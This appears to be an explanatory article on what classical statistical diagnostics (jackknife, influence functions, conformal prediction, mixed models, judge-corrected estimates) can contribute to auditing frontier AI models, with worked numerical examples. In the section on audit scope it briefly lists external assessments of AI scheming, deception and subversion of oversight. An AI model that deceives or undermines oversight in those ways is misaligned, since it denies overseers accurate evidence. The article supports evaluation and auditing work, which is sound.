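# What classical statistical diagnostics can and cannot contribute to auditing frontier AI models

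## What the diagnostics assume and what an audit measures

Statistical diagnostics are procedures for checking how much trust a computed result deserves. They assess how much a result depends on a few observations, how much it would vary in a new sample, whether it holds under other reasonable analyses, and how often a prediction rule will be wrong. Statisticians developed most of them in the second half of the twentieth century for averages and regressions on modest data sets. Auditors now use them on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An audit is a structured examination, by the developer or an outsider, of whether evidence supports claims about a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards.

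Many such claims are stated as a single number. For example, a developer might report that its model complied with 3% of harmful requests because it gave harmful answers to 15 of 500 items (an item is one question, task or prompt).

Suppose a model complies with 15 of 500 harmful requests, a rate of 3%. Fifteen is a small count, and another 500 requests from the same pool could easily have produced 10 or 20. The rate may also depend heavily on one task family, a group of similar items whose results tend to rise and fall together. If nine of the 15 came from twenty rewordings of one request for malware presented as fiction, the rate without that family would be 6 in 480, or 1.25%. The rate can change with the analyst's decisions too. If the grader marked 20 further answers as partly harmful and the analyst counted them as refusals, counting them as compliance instead would raise the rate to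 7%. Finally, the developer may have run every item with a safety filter that some customers can switch off. The rate would then be correct for the filtered system but would not describe the system used by customers who switch the filter off.

### Estimands, estimators and what the tools take for granted

More items would reduce the sampling problem but would not affect the filter problem. Statisticians use the terms "estimand" and "estimator" to distinguish the two. The estimand is the real-world quantity that a reported number is supposed to measure. In the example, it might be the share of harmful requests that the system will comply with when customers use it next month. The estimator is the rule for calculating an estimate of that quantity from data, in this case compliances divided by requests.

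A standard error measures only how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to the next. For a proportion p from n independent items it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 15 in 500, that is 0.76 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 4.5%. The formula does not account for the filter. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, illustrates this limitation with a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. The items came from a popular tutorial site, and the top-scoring models were the ones whose training data included it. The scores are reproducible, but they measure memory for particular solutions, so a narrower interval around them would not help show whether the models can code.

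One condition under which the classical tools work is convexity. A loss is the quantity that a fitting procedure minimises, and it is convex when a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For example, the average is the value m that minimises the sum of the squared distances (x − m)². The graph of that sum is a bowl with a single lowest point, and deleting one observation moves that point slightly. The loss of a large neural network has many low regions. Two training runs on the same data with different random starting values usually end in different regions, so "the model without this training example" could refer to many different models.

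The other condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the observations leaves their joint probability unchanged. It is weaker than independence, since cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next. Requests logged in March and June are not exchangeable if attackers learned a new technique in between, because the content of the requests then depends on the date.

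The tools depend on these conditions to different degrees. The jackknife estimates uncertainty by recomputing a result with each observation or group left out in turn, so the estimator must be practical to recompute many times. An influence function avoids this recomputation by using a first-order approximation to the effect of slightly changing one observation's weight, but it requires a loss that is well-behaved near its minimum. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate. It places no condition on the shape of the model's loss and needs no access to the model's internals, but the guarantee holds only if the held-out examples and new cases are exchangeable.

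Even where the loss is convex, an influence function can give a very different result from the deletion it approximates. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2026) compares the two by giving each observation a weight, where 1 leaves the data unchanged and 0 deletes the observation. An influence function measures the effect of a small change in the weight from 1, while the jackknife reduces the weight to 0. The results are nearly equal in a large linear regression with no unusual observations, but they diverge at high leverage. Leverage measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly an observation's position among the inputs lets it pull the fitted result towards itself. For an observation with leverage 0.9 that misses the fitted line by one standard deviation of the noise, Plummer's formulas for a Bayesian linear regression give an influence of 1.3 for the small change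 and 10.4 for deletion. Auditors searching for decisive observations need to find points like this, so deletion is the better choice wherever it takes little compute.

### What the tools were built for

The people who devised these methods mostly had small fits in mind. Maurice Quenouille introduced the idea of recomputing an estimate with part of the data left out in 1949 and generalised it in 1956, to reduce the bias of estimates from short series. In 1958 John Tukey saw that the same recomputed values yield a standard error, and he named the method the jackknife. Frank Hampel's influence curve (1974) came from robust statistics, which was concerned with gross errors in data. The curve shows how far an estimate moves when a small amount of contamination is placed at a given value. As that value becomes more extreme, the effect on the mean grows without limit, while the effect on the median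 stays bounded.

In regression, a single case can determine the fitted line yet look unremarkable in a plot of the residuals. R. Dennis Cook's 1977 paper addressed this problem with Cook's distance, which measures how far all the fitted values move when one observation is dropped. *Regression Diagnostics* (1980), which David Belsley, Edwin Kuh and Roy Welsch wrote largely for economists, collected similar deletion measures, along with checks for predictors that nearly duplicate one another.

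Conformal prediction, by contrast, came from machine learning, where Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. They wanted to attach a valid error rate to the predictions of an algorithm whose inner workings nobody can model, a problem much closer to an auditor's. Sensitivity analysis, which recomputes a conclusion under other plausible assumptions to see whether it changes, has no single inventor. In a famous early example from 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the link between smoking and lung cancer.

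### Three objects of diagnosis

An auditor can apply a diagnostic to the analysis of test results, to the training run that produced the model, or to the deployed system. The diagnostic's assumptions hold to very different degrees in each.

| Object | Can someone refit it? | Is the loss convex? | Are the data exchangeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of test results | Yes, usually in seconds | Yes for averages and most common regressions | Roughly, if items come at random from one pool; with task families, only whole families at best |
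| Training run | Not at full scale; only smaller stand-ins | No | No, since order and stage matter |
| Deployed system | The threshold or monitor on top, yes; the model inside, no | Yes for a simple threshold, no for the model | Only while users and settings stay as they were |

Classical diagnostics are well suited to analyzing test results. Five hundred rows of zeros and ones are a smaller problem than many that Cook or Tukey worked on, and an auditor can delete each row and each task family in turn within a morning. Because the loss is convex, the rate without a given twenty items has a single value, which the auditor can compute exactly.

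Training is nearly the opposite case, because a developer performs one enormous run and does not repeat it to see what would have happened without a given document. Developers also train in stages, each building on the last, and in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data it then trains on. Removing an early example could therefore change the later data as well as the fit. Influence functions can still rank training examples, but the ranking approximates the result of an experiment that nobody ran. Auditors may wrongly extend their confidence in analyses of test results to training, partly because both fields use the word "influence".

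Exchangeability is the weak point when the system is deployed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "configuration drift" for changes that make the system in use differ from the one tested, such as enabling a new tool, relaxing a filter threshold, or routing some users to a different model. Evaluators have also found providers switching to a compressed or weaker model under heavy load without telling anyone. An auditor can recompute a threshold on new data in seconds, and the loss that defines it is typically convex, so the calculation runs without revealing that the old cases no longer resemble the new ones.

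### What audits cover and what auditors can reach

A good part of an audit is not statistical. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work by third parties with deep access to non-public information, and they want it to cover intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and emergent social effects such as addiction to AI. Much of the evidence would be interviews, security controls and records of who approved a release, and diagnostics such as the jackknife don't help with those. The diagnostics apply to the measured part, which is still large. For GPT-5, OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside assessments of long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception and subversion of oversight, the feasibility of wet-lab planning, and offensive cybersecurity.

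Which diagnostics an auditor can use depends on access. An auditor who has only a published percentage and the number of items can compute a standard error, assuming the items are independent, but nothing more. With item-by-item results labelled by task family, the auditor can also run the jackknife, do deletion checks and reanalyze the results under other scoring rules, all without access to the model. Such a file would usually be easy to share, so it seems odd that so much of the argument about access concerns weights.

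Query access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs, lets an auditor write new test items, vary the prompt format, and collect fresh labelled examples for a conformal threshold. Access to the weights adds gradients and internal activations. Influence functions need both this access and the training data for training-data attribution, the estimation of which training examples contributed to a given behaviour.

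The usual labels for access don't show what an auditor could examine, because papers define them differently. Brundage and colleagues define white-box access as weights, architecture and full activations, and put training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, counts training data as part of white-box access. Its grey-box investigator has no access to model internals, only to the deployment surface (logs, systemprompts and records of tool calls). In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box means log-probabilities, some activations and the ability to fine-tune. A report that mentions only "white-box access" therefore leaves it unclear whether anyone could have traced a behaviour to its source in the training data. A business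 that rents a model but keeps its own logs may also be better placed to spot configuration drift than an auditor who has the weights.

Auditors' access to AI systems has changed quickly. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes the customary division, in which internal teams see everything and external researchers mostly send queries. Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. They proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest rests on a few weeks or months of query access with some extras, such as output probabilities. The second includes subsets of the training data, and the third includes the training data itself. They thought the third level might be feasible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. Outsiders also often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before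 release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that this misses risks that arise earlier, while the company is already using the model internally.

Several developers gave outside evaluators more access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI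 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a passage from the announcement that offers resources including model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs.

The terms of the individual pilots are narrower than that list. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and says that this is not comparable to employee-level access. The transcripts are well suited to analysing test results, provided Transluce can learn how OpenAI selected them, because size alone does not make a sample chosen by the developer exchangeable with the rest. Apollo's pilot was to include relevant training data and checkpoints. In early December Apollo complained that OpenAI had cut the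 scope, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the group might be unable to reach a definite finding. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the complaint a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, selected training data from part of a run would let an auditor compare the examples in that selection, but not search everything the model learned from. For now, probably only the developers can attempt such a search.

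Readers of an audit usually have less evidence than the auditor had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside statistician would therefore want to rerun the analysis under different assumptions, but the published report does not contain the data to do so.

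## Deciding what a test score estimates

Before running any diagnostic on a file of test results, an auditor has to decide what quantity to estimate (the estimand), because one file can support several estimates with very different margins of error. The auditor has to decide which system the score describes. In a question-and-answer test, that is usually the model alone. In an agentic test, where the model works through a task with tools, Stanford AIMS Lab counts the model together with its scaffold, the surrounding software that directs search, tool use and recovery from errors. A pass rate from such a test is weak evidence of how the same model would perform in a better scaffold. The auditor also has to decide whether the score concerns only the questions in the test or others like them.

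### These questions, or questions like them

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report calls performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark "benchmark accuracy", and performance on all the potential questions similar to those "generalized accuracy". The same percentage can estimate both, but the margins of error differ.

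Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. A model always gets 120 of them right, never gets 40 right, and gets the remaining 40 right half the time, so its expected score is 70%. Write p for the chance of passing a given question. The within-question variance W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how inconsistent the model is when it meets the same question again. Here it is 0.05, and all of it comes from the 40 coin-flip questions. The between-question variance B measures how much p differs from one question to the next, and here it is 0.16. With n questions and K trials of each, the squared standard errors are:

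- benchmark accuracy: W / (nK)
- generalized accuracy: (B + W/K) / n

| Trials per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 2.9 points |

Running ten times as many trials cuts the standard error for benchmark accuracy by two thirds but barely reduces the one for generalized accuracy. Repetition averages out the model's inconsistency, but a different 200 questions might have included 30 or 50 that the model can't answer, and only more questions reduce that uncertainty. For a single trial, the usual standard error for a proportion is 3.2 points. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, explains that the usual formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

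Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy is weak. Suppose a second model always solves 16 of the questions that the first never solves, never solves 10 that the first always does, and otherwise matches it. It scores 73%. With ten trials per question, the 95% interval for the difference in benchmark accuracy runs from 1.6 to 4.4 points, so the second model is better at these questions. The interval for the difference in generalized accuracy runs from about −2 to 8 points, because the second model's lead depends on the 26 questions where the two differ, and a fresh draw of questions might favour the first model.

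Safety claims nearly always need generalized accuracy, since attackers don't keep to a test's wording. Benchmark accuracy suits narrower jobs, such as checking whether an update broke a model's refusals on a fixed list of prompts. But hardly any benchmark is a random sample from a defined population, which weakens claims about generalized accuracy. Experts wrote the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and its makers kept those that other experts could answer and most non-experts could not. The "similar questions" are therefore those that the same writing and filtering might have produced, which may not be the population a reader has in mind.

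### A model for passes and failures

Keller and colleagues recommend a tool that is common in other fields and rare in AI evaluation, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In a basic version for pass/fail results, y is 1 if model i passes question j on trial k, and 0 otherwise:

- yᵢⱼₖ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢⱼ)
- log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = βᵢ − dⱼ
- dⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The first line treats each trial as a coin flip that comes up "pass" with probability pᵢⱼ. In the second, the log-odds of passing equal the model's ability βᵢ minus the question's difficulty dⱼ. The third line treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, and the analyst estimates its spread σ from the data. This last assumption allows the analyst to draw conclusions about questions outside the test.

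Generalized accuracy is the pass probability averaged over the whole distribution of difficulties. Converting βᵢ directly into a percentage instead gives the pass probability on a question of average difficulty. With βᵢ = 1.5 and σ = 2, a model passes 82% of the time on a question of average difficulty but about 72% of the time across all questions.

The choice of which terms to treat as random determines what a score estimates. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on questions about research papers, with a fixed effect for each question and a random effect for each paper. Its results therefore extend to other papers, but only for the same questions. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) treats both its 428 items and the nine subtests that contain them as random. This supports a broader claim, though nine is a small number for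 estimating how much subtests vary.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). In NIST's published comparison for GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gives much the same generalized accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. It also estimates each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. An auditor could use these estimates to find questions with wrong answer keys.

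Tasks with the same average score can vary in different ways. Models scored roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Results varied more between questions on the penguin task and more between repeated answers to the same question on the fallacies task. For pass/fail results with a given average μ, these two variances always add up to μ(1 − μ), about 0.14 here, so a task with more of one must have less of the other.

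The split matters a great deal when the items are harmful requests. Two models could each refuse 83% of the time. One refuses any request with probability 0.83 on every attempt, so an attacker who tries a request ten times has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. The other always complies with 17% of requests and never with the rest, so retrying a refused request never works. Testing each request once would give the same expected refusal rate for both models.

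### What the extra precision costs

The mixed model gets its narrower intervals by assuming more. The version above assumes that the same questions are hard for all models, that difficulties follow a bell curve, that the questions are a random draw, and that repeated trials of a question are independent once its difficulty is known. The pair of models in the earlier example violates the first assumption, because each always solves questions that the other never does. A mixed model without a separate term for how each model does on each question would treat much of that pattern as noise and could make the comparison look more certain than it is. Questions in the same task family are not independent, so the analysis also needs either another random term or clustered standard errors, which treat the family as the unit.

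An auditor can check most of this by simulation, which means fitting the model, generating artificial data sets from it, and seeing whether the real data look like one of them. Useful comparisons include the share of questions that every model passes, the share that none does, and how often a weaker model beats a stronger one on an item. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, ran a stricter check on their own mixed model of how AI judges rate research proposals. They froze the fitted model, collected 100 new batches of ratings, and simulated 500 data sets under the same orderings. The 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 quantities they compared. Simulation can't test whether the questions were a fair sample, because the data contain no information about the questions that were left out.

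The fit can also fail, because the software searches for the best parameters step by step and sometimes stops without finding them. Packages differ in how often this happens. Li (2026), in *A Comparison of R Packages for Estimating Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, found that one of two Bayesian packages converged reliably, while the other was too slow for much practical use. An audit report should name the package and state whether the fit converged.

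### Small and nested data sets

A single agentic task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation, so an auditor may have ten results where a question-and-answer benchmark has thousands. The UK AI Security Institute built *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) for this situation. It treats the data as nested, with repeated attempts grouped into items, items into subdomains such as one coding benchmark, and subdomains into domains such as coding or reasoning. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates all the levels together and uses results from one group to inform the estimates for neighbouring groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. The paper recommends this model even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where the usual formulas become unreliable.

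Pooling changes little when data are plentiful. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the paper reports 47% on 1,257 coding items, with a 95% interval of 44% to 49%, and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items, with an interval of 83% to 85%. The ordinary formula for a proportion gives almost the same intervals. The overall score, however, depends on the weighting. Weighting all items equally gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, whereas HiBayES weights the two domains equally and puts the overall estimate midway between them, at around two thirds. Both figures are valid, so the auditor has to say which weighting the claim requires.

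When data are scarce, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, which is a statement, made before seeing the results, of how plausible each possible value is. Suppose an agent fails all five tasks in one family, but the analyst expects a pass rate of around 50% based on its results elsewhere. A simple way to include that expectation is to add imaginary tasks to the real ones and count half of the imaginary ones as passed. Adding two imaginary tasks gives an estimate of 1/7, or 14%. Adding eight gives 31%, and adding forty gives 44%. If the agent had instead failed fifty tasks out of fifty, the same three priors would give 2%, 7% and 22%, so the strongest prior would still keep the estimate well above the other two.

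A hierarchical model can estimate from the data how strongly to pull group estimates towards each other, provided there are enough groups. With only two or three, the strength of the pull depends largely on the prior for the spread between groups. In the Claude example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that assumes domains probably lie within a few percentage points of each other. The actual gap was 37 points, and the data, with thousands of items, outweighed the prior. If an auditor used the same prior with ten tasks per domain, the estimates would be pulled towards each other. For an agent that was weak in general but alarmingly good at one dangerous task family, the pooled estimate would understate that ability. Reporting each group's raw counts beside its pooled estimate, and refitting under a looser prior, would reveal the problem.

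In the paper's checks, the analyst first simulates scores from the prior alone, before using any data, to see whether it implies absurd scores. After fitting the model, the analyst checks whether separate runs of the sampling algorithm agree. One example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task and model. Most tasks came out as all passes or all failures. A binomial model, under which results would cluster around a typical rate, fitted this badly. A beta-binomial model, which allows each task its own success probability, fitted much better.

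One decision rule in HiBayES, by Luettgau and colleagues, treats two models as equivalent when the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is suspect because less testing tends to widen a model's interval. A model tested on five tasks might have an interval from 15% to 85%, which would contain almost any competitor's. Under this rule, a developer could show that a new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor by barely testing it. A sound equivalence claim needs a margin fixed in advance and an interval for the difference between the models that falls inside that margin.

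### When an AI judge does the grading

All of this assumes that each output was correctly scored as a one or a zero. When there are thousands of open-ended transcripts, another language model usually judges whether each one shows misbehaviour. Scoring more transcripts makes the average score more precise but doesn't correct the judge's systematic errors.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small set of human labels to measure the error in the judge's average, then subtracts that error from the judge's average on the large set. Suppose a judge flags 8% of 10,000 transcripts. Humans and the judge both label another 500, drawn at random from the same pool. The judge flags 45 of these and the humans flag 30, including 25 that both flag. The judge's rate on the labelled set is therefore 9% and the humans' rate is 6%, so the corrected rate for the large set is 8% − (9% − 6%) = 5%.

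*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of this estimate as the sum of two parts. The first is the sampling variance of the judge's rate on the large set, 0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000, which is tiny. The second is the variance of the disagreement between judge and humans, 0.0491, divided by 500. The resulting standard error is 1.03 percentage points, compared with 1.06 for the 6% estimate from the 500 human labels alone. The 10,000 judged transcripts add almost no precision because the judge's disagreements with humans vary nearly as much as the human labels.

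The correction was still necessary. The raw judge rate of 8% has a standard error of 0.27 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 7.5% to 8.5%. That interval excludes both the corrected rate and the human rate. Yet this judge agrees with humans on 95% of transcripts. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.64, and researchers usually call that substantial agreement.

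Tuning recovers some of the lost precision. The tuned estimate is the human rate plus λ times the difference between the judge's rate on the large set and its rate on the labelled set, or 6% + λ(8% − 9%). Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased even if the judge is biased. Chen and colleagues' formula for the best λ gives about 0.52 here, for an estimate of 5.5% and a standard error of 0.82 points. Matching that standard error with human labels alone would take about 850 labels, so using the judge is equivalent to adding about 350 human labels.

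An older approach estimates how often the judge correctly flags true cases and how often it wrongly flags others, then uses these estimates to solve for the true rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds a hypothesis test this way and controls its false-positive rate. In the transcript example, the classical version of the calculation gives 4.7% with a standard error of about 1.25 points, which is larger than the standard error without the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than this approach in large samples.

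### How much a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a ceiling on these savings. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. To see roughly why, suppose a model answers wrongly 10% of the time and its judge errs 10% of the time, independently. The judge then marks 18% of all answers wrong, of which half are actually right, so human labels are still needed to separate the two groups. With this judge, each human label is worth about 1.6 labels used alone, and the figure approaches 2 only as both models near perfection. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice are smaller than the limit.

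The ceiling matters most for audits of the strongest models, because no better model is available to judge them. It doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing, as when a judge can run a program to see whether it works. Where the judgement is a matter of preference, even a strong judge may help little. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 39,716 comparisons between chatbot answers and agreed with the human preference 68% of the time. If each side wins about half the comparisons, model labels with that level of agreement add only as much precision as about 15% more human labels would.

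*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tests the methods on the small samples that most evaluators have. It introduces evalstats, a Python package, and adapts nine standard hypothesis tests to use PPI. In simulations with biased and noisy judges and no true difference between conditions, the corrected tests kept false positives near the intended 5%. The same tests on raw judge scores did not, and for ratings on a numeric scale the false-positive rate was highest at agreement levels that researchers call almost perfect. This is probably because a judge with little random noise makes a small constant bias look statistically significant.

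Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and has evalstats report no results for fewer than 15. Based on these simulations, a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human scores is at least 0.4, and not worth using if it is below 0.2. The judge in the transcript example has a squared correlation of 0.43, just above the higher threshold.

Those minimums are too low for rare misbehaviour. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, a random sample of 30 contains no harmful case about 74% of the time. The judge and humans may then agree on all 30, which makes the estimated correction zero and leaves the judge's raw rate unchanged, with a narrow interval around it. Arawjo acknowledges that evalstats doesn't yet guard against perfect agreement, and suggests adding two imaginary disagreements per condition, one in each direction. An auditor of rare harms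 would do better to count the human-confirmed cases in the labelled set and distrust the correction if there are only a handful.

PPI also fails if people choose which transcripts to label. Reviewers tend to read the ones the judge flagged, but in the example they would have found the 20 false alarms and none of the five misses. Adjusting the judge's instructions after looking at the labelled transcripts also biases the estimate, because the judge then performs better on those transcripts than on the rest.

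Showing the judge transcripts in batches can also affect its verdicts. Li and Ding gave three judges the same 30 proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. Batched verdicts are therefore not independent, although the standard errors above assume they are. Judging one transcript at a time avoids the problem but costs more.

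Even a perfect correction only recovers what the human labellers would have said. If their rubric is vague, or they don't know enough chemistry to recognise a working synthesis route, the corrected score estimates their opinion. Having two people label the same transcripts independently would at least show how much that opinion varies.

### Whether the items measure the danger

A score can measure the wrong thing even when the population of questions is defensible, the model is well checked and the labels have been corrected. The property an evaluation is supposed to measure, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, is called a construct. Stanford AIMS Lab calls an evaluation valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. No interval can establish validity, as the coding benchmark taken from a tutorial site illustrates.

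Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, used a method named BenchMIRT to infer which underlying abilities drive scores on different benchmarks. Scores on WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, tracked general reasoning more closely than safety. Models that reasoned better scored lower, because the scoring gave the same credit for refusing a question as for failing to answer it. A model that knows how to culture a pathogen but declines to explain can therefore score the same as one that doesn't know how. The two pose different risks if someone removes the refusals by fine-tuning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators often group with safety benchmarks, also tracked reasoning more closely than safety.

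Evidence about the construct has to come from outside the score. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests checking whether a test agrees with other measures of the same property, diverges from measures of different properties, and predicts an outcome that people care about. To measure knowledge better with WMDP, an auditor could count refusals separately from wrong answers, then retest a version of the model trained not to refuse. To learn whether the knowledge helps anyone, the auditor would need a test that more closely resembles misuse, such as a trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory protocol with and without the model.

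## Calculating uncertainty by leaving out groups of tasks

An auditor who has decided what a score estimates still needs a margin of error for it. The usual formula for a proportion assumes that items are independent, but those in one task family are not. The jackknife can allow for this because the auditor chooses what to leave out. It has four steps:

1. Divide the results into G units, which can be single items or whole families.
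2. Leave out one unit, recompute the score from the rest, and put the unit back. Repeat for every unit.
3. Average the G leave-out results and add up their squared deviations from that average.
4. Multiply the sum by (G − 1)/G to get the variance. Its square root is the standard error.

Any two leave-out results share most of their data, so they differ far less than results from separate samples would. Step 4 corrects for this by multiplying the sum by nearly 1 instead of dividing it by G − 1, as an ordinary variance does.

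For a simple average of n items, the jackknife gives the usual standard error of the mean. Leaving out item xᵢ moves the average x̄ by (x̄ − xᵢ)/(n − 1). Squaring these shifts, adding them up and multiplying by (n − 1)/n gives Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n(n − 1)), which is the square of that standard error. The jackknife is therefore useful only when the units are groups, or when the score is a quantity such as a ratio or a regression coefficient whose standard error has no simple formula.

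### Five families of four tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks, four in each of five families. It succeeds at 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 tasks in the respective families, so its overall score is 0.5.

| Successes in the family left out | Successes in the other 16 tasks | Leave-out result | Squared deviation from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.375 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.4375 | 0.0039 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
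| 1 | 9 | 0.5625 | 0.0039 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.625 | 0.0156 |

The squared deviations add up to 0.0391. Multiplying by 4/5 gives a variance of 0.03125 and a standard error of 0.177. Treating the tasks as independent gives a standard error of 0.112, so the 20 tasks provide only as much information as eight independent ones.

A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, but a standard error based on only five families is imprecise. The t distribution with G − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom allows for this by raising the multiplier to 2.78. The interval then runs from 0.01 to 0.99, compared with 0.28 to 0.72 when tasks are assumed to be independent, so the results provide almost no information about how the agent would do on new families.

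### Why the unit matters more than the formula

Leaving out single tasks instead of families gives a standard error of 0.115. This differs by 0.003 from the standard error the usual formula gives with the task as the unit, and by about 0.06 from the one obtained by leaving out families.

An auditor can choose which unit to leave out by asking what would change if someone rebuilt the test from scratch. If the builder would think up new families, the auditor should leave out whole families. If the claim concerns only these five families, the families are fixed and only the choice of tasks within each one is uncertain, which gives a standard error of about 0.09. In both cases, repeated attempts at a task should stay together.

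A published margin of error is hard to interpret without knowing whether it reflects variation between questions or between repeated runs. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reported that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the 322 questions of a virology test. If the questions are treated as a sample of possible virology questions, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 2.8 points. A margin of 0.3 points is more like the variation expected between repeated runs on the same questions.

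In a safety test, one family can account for nearly all of the uncertainty. The model discussed earlier complied with 15 of 500 harmful requests, and nine of those 15 were rewordings of a single request. Suppose the test had 25 families of 20 items, with these nine compliances in one family and the other six in six different families. Leaving out one family at a time gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.76 when the items are treated as independent. The family with nine compliances accounts for 90% of the variance. The 95% interval runs from −0.7% to 6.7%. A compliance rate cannot be negative, so the lower limit is a sign that a symmetric interval is the wrong shape for these data.

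### Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

For averages, clustered standard errors give nearly the same result without recomputing anything. Social scientists developed them, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic paper, brought them into language-model evaluation. The analyst adds up each family's deviations from the overall score, squares each total, sums the squares and divides by n². In the example the totals are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which gives a variance of 10/400 and a standard error of about 0.16. The jackknife's 0.177 is larger because its variance includes an extra factor of G/(G − 1), here 5/4. With 50 families of equal size, the two standard errors would differ by 1%.

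Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10. An auditor has to calculate these ratios because the number of questions per group isn't enough to predict them.

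The bootstrap is a third option. The analyst draws five families at random from the five, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, then recomputes the score. After thousands of repetitions, the standard deviation of the recomputed scores is the standard error (about 0.16 in the example), and the middle 95% of them form an interval.

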